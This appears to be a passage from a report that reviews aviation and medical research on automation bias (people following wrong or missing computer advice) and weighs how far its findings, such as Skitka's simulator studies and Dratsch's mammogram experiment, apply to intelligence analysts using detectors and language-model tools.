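For other researchers to recompute the scores, a report needs at least the following:

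- how many analysts the researchers invited, how many finished, and the reason for each exclusion
- how many items each analyst judged, how many had wrong advice, whether these were the same for everyone, and the real tool's error rate if the agency will release it
- when the advice appeared, whether analysts could skip it, what they knew about the tool's accuracy, and whether they got feedback
- how the researchers established the correct answers
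- for every decision, an anonymous analyst number, the item, its position and session, the first answer if there was one, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer
- if the agency won't release individual decisions, the counts of the eight patterns for each analyst and each item, or, without first answers, the counts of right and wrong advice accepted and rejected, with the unaided group's answers to the same items
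- the formula and denominator of every score, including the treatment of missing answers and unseen advice
- the statistical model, the estimated correlations within analysts and within items, and every departure from the registered plan

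## Applying findings from medicine and aviation

Even in a well-designed study of 32 analysts, Helen won't have time to test many of her questions. Research from medicine and aviation may help answer some of them. Since the 1990s, researchers in both fields have studied what people do when a computer misleads them. Their participants include doctors and pilots who, like analysts, are accountable for their mistakes. The hard part is deciding which results also hold for analysts.

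### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the results should have set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the 80 participants were student volunteers, not pilots.

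*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. The student also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and gave instructions, but it failed to announce 6 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

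| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with wrong instructions | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains when the other figures are subtracted from the unaided group's total.)

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it, and followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. They still handled 5 more events correctly overall than the unaided students, with 11 more when the aid was right and 6 fewer when it was wrong. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided group outperformed the aided one, but in Skitka's figures this is true only of the 12 events the aid got wrong.

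The students also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. On a questionnaire, they would have appeared to trust it too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of .66).

In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, who all used the aid and worked either alone or in pairs. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Students taught about both kinds of error followed 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

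Professional pilots made similar mistakes in *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, although they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there, which is another reason to log what people look at instead of asking them afterwards.

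### Doctors and nurses with wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from several fields with a focus on healthcare. In a thesis that includes the review, Goddard describes 74 studies, most of which found that computer advice improved performance overall. The thesis also reports that pilots in a 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues missed 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to flag, and that their rate of commission errors was zero. The zero rate needs checking against the original paper, because false memories of expected cues suggest that some pilots did act on false warnings.

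Goddard combined four medical studies that compared people who saw wrong computer output with people who worked without it. Three studies tested reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and one tested nurses checking drug orders. People who saw the wrong output made the corresponding mistake in 54 percent of decisions (231 of 427), compared with 42 percent (172 of 407) for people who worked without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so the wrong output made the mistake about a quarter more likely. Many of the people who made the mistake after seeing the wrong output would have made it without any advice.

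Helen can't apply that result directly to analysts. Suppose her analysts mistake a certain kind of truck for a launcher 10 percent of the time when they work alone. A wrong label would bring that rate to about 13 percent if it raises the risk by a quarter, or to 22 percent if it adds 12 percentage points, as in the medical studies. The medical data give no reason to prefer either forecast.

The rate at which people accept wrong computer advice also varies widely within medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants followed wrong advice from prescribing software 52 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the condition.

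Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks, usually when people were diagnosing a problem and the computer's answer was hard to check. Researchers had previously thought it occurred only when people were doing several things at once, as in a cockpit. The finding matters for analysts, who often work on one image or report at a time. However, only 6 of the 40 studies came from healthcare, and few tested whether the errors were significantly more common than in a control group.

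### What studies of current AI add

Skitka's experiments used an aid that announced events on a 1990s computer screen. The error rates they measured are out of date, since a language model can produce an answer with supporting arguments and sources. But the basic finding, that wrong advice from an aid can mislead its users, still holds. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model biased physicians' diagnoses. The paper gives no effect size, so it supports only the direction of the effect.

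The 46 physicians discussed earlier also switched from right answers to a language model's wrong ones, mostly when a citation seemed to support the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, confident language may increase automation bias, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Newer studies suggest that over-reliance is not always the main danger. In the six diagnostic studies that Cabitza and colleagues analysed, doctors rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Campagner and colleagues found that AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays, while in the MRI study doctors tended to stick to their first answers. The same profession can therefore rely too much on one tool and too little on another. Kahn and colleagues give a military example of too little reliance. In their account,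 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

### A test of transfer

To decide whether a finding applies to analysts, Helen can start with what causes it. People may miss errors because their attention is elsewhere, because checking takes too much effort, or because they feel the tool or a colleague is responsible. A finding is more likely to carry over if the same cause is present in analysts' work. She can then compare the kind of task, the feedback people get, how often the tool is wrong, and whether anyone is trying to deceive the tool. The table gives rough answers for typical cases.

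| | Monitoring a cockpit | Reading medical scans | Screening satellite images | Strategic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Responding to alarms | Search and classification | Search and classification | Open judgment |
| Checking the tool | A glance at a gauge | A closer look at the scan | A closer look, or a new image | Hours of reading, sometimes no way to check |
| Feedback | Often within seconds | Sometimes, from later tests | Sometimes, from later evidence | Months later or never |
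| Tool's error rate | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable on ordinary images | Often undefined |
| Deliberate deception | Rare | Rare | Decoys and camouflage | Planted reports and false statements |

Image screening closely resembles radiology in every row except the last. That difference affects how easily people can spot the computer's mistakes. In one study that Goddard describes, the computer's false alarms generally differed from the ones people raised, so image readers could easily dismiss them. But an adversary designs a decoy to look like a launcher, and if it fools both the detector and the analyst, the detector's label will not look wrong to her.

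Strategic assessment differs from both medicine and aviation. Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which people could check the automation and do the task themselves. An analyst judging a country's foreign policy in ten years cannot check a tool's forecast that way, so the 40 studies provide little evidence about this part of her work. They may still apply to other parts, such as checking whether a draft has quoted a report correctly.

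The best argument for applying these findings to analysts is that very different people make similar errors. Students, pilots, doctors and nurses have all accepted wrong machine output about gauges, heartbeats or drug doses. Analysts have the same limits on their attention, so they would probably make these errors too. But only three of the studies in Goddard's review were military, and the pooled analysis included only four studies, too few to test for publication bias.

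The best argument against applying these findings to analysts is that analysts' training and working arrangements may change the rate of errors. Analysts learn to ask where a claim came from and who might want them to believe it. If they treat a detector as another source that can be wrong or deceived, they may accept fewer of its mistakes than a doctor would. Skitka's study shows that training can help, though students who were taught about automation errors still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Training in source criticism also gives analysts more practice in questioning claims than in noticing missing ones.

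Supervisors and colleagues also review an analyst's work. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 16 percent of errors get past both, but 40 percent get through if both miss the same errors because they rely on the detector. Skitka's pairs were closer to the second case, but they watched the same screen at the same time, and the co-pilot was also doing multiplication problems. An agency's reviewer usually works later and without a competing task, so review may work better there. Researchers can test this by logging the errors each person catches.

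### People miss what the tool fails to flag

The likely cause of this finding is that people look where the tool directs them, so it should also hold for image screening. A platform that produces millions of detections is useful largely because analysts don't have to search every part of every image, so they will probably miss some of what the platform leaves unmarked.

The effect will differ in size for analysts. Skitka's unaided students missed almost nothing, since a gauge in the red is obvious. Analysts may miss a camouflaged launcher even without a detector. If they miss 40 percent of such launchers without one, using a detector can't multiply that rate by 14, as the aid did for the students. Studies in radiology don't give a reliable figure either. In four of the studies Goddard reviewed, readers using inaccurate software missed more abnormalities and raised more false alarms, while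 other researchers looked for automation bias and found none.

Deception makes omissions more dangerous than their average rate would imply. An adversary, unlike a tumour, can deliberately exploit the conditions in which software performs badly. If it learns that a detector misses launchers under netting, it can put all of its launchers under netting, and then even a detector with a low overall miss rate would miss most of the launchers that matter.

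Pilots and doctors sometimes miss a problem that an automated aid fails to flag. In strategic assessment, the equivalent error is overlooking a relevant report that a machine-written draft leaves out. The cause could be the same, since the draft directs the analyst's attention. The studies of pilots and doctors don't show how often analysts make this error, so an agency would have to measure it by deliberately leaving relevant reports out of drafts and recording how often analysts notice.

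### Steady accuracy lowers checking

Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* likewise warns that more accurate software makes clinicians less able to notice when it fails. An unreliable tool would not solve this problem, because people may stop consulting it or do worse with it than they would alone.

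Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare, so Helen should count the errors that remain as well as the share that analysts catch. Suppose a detector mislabels 20 of 100 images and analysts catch 75 percent of the mistakes, which leaves 5. An update then cuts the detector's mistakes to 4, but analysts check less and catch only 25 percent of them. That leaves 3 mistakes, fewer than before, even though automation bias has increased. If the update had cut the detector's mistakes only to 8, the same drop in checking would have left 6, more than before the update.

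For image screening, the finding probably transfers wherever analysts can see that the tool is usually right. The effect may be more harmful there than in medicine, because an adversary can exploit the trust that a good record creates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions shown to radiologists were all correct, so that they would find the system credible, and wrong ones came later. An adversary who lets a detector succeed for months before introducing a new decoy would create similar conditions.

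The finding is much less certain for strategic assessment, where a forecasting tool cannot build a visible track record in a few weeks. Analysts may still check the tool less over time if nobody reports mistakes, but they would be responding to a lack of feedback, which neither the cockpit nor the prescribing experiments tested.

### Expertise protects only partly

Dratsch and colleagues give the clearest numbers on expertise. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

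| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners when the suggestions were wrong, but they still misread over half of those mammograms. A test that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the value of expertise.

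The figures are not a forecast for a real clinic or an intelligence agency, because the researchers made up the suggestions, 30 percent of the later ones were wrong, and each experience group had only nine radiologists on average. The comparison also doesn't separate the harm from wrong suggestions from the benefit of right ones. That would require ratings the same radiologists made without suggestions.

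For image screening, it is reasonable to expect expertise to protect analysts partly from wrong advice. The task is similar, and the cadets in the aircraft experiment also followed wrong advice less often than the public, though they still sometimes followed it. An agency should not exempt its senior analysts from tests because it assumes they will catch the errors. The type of expertise matters too, because an analyst who has spent years looking at real launchers may have seen very few good decoys.

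Experts in strategic assessment have less opportunity to learn which of their judgments were right. A senior analyst may know more about a country and still be no better at telling when a tool's forecast is wrong. She could also reject good advice because she is confident in her own view. The radiologists' results therefore don't show whether experience would help her. A study would have to measure both how often analysts accept wrong forecasts and how often they reject good advice.

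### Explanations do not reliably help

An explanation is useful if it makes a mistake easier to find, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations may have done for the physicians. Supporting information may not help even when people look at it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes studies in which participants had opened enough information to see that the computer was wrong and still made the error.

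This finding gives an agency a reason not to buy a tool just because it explains its outputs, but no reason to expect the explanations to fail. In image screening, an explanation could point to the part of the vehicle that led to the label, which an analyst can check in seconds. It is doubtful that this would help with decoys, because the decoy's builder has probably copied that part.

The warning is stronger for strategic assessment, where the tool's explanation is usually an argument and checking it may take as long as writing the assessment. If an adversary has planted a report, the tool may cite it as evidence, and an analyst who follows the citation will find a real document that says what the tool claims. She then needs to ask who wrote the report and how they knew. Analysts are trained to do this, but the medical studies did not test it. Helen could test this by adding a planted report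 to some of the case files and recording whether analysts question its origin before they accept the tool's conclusion.
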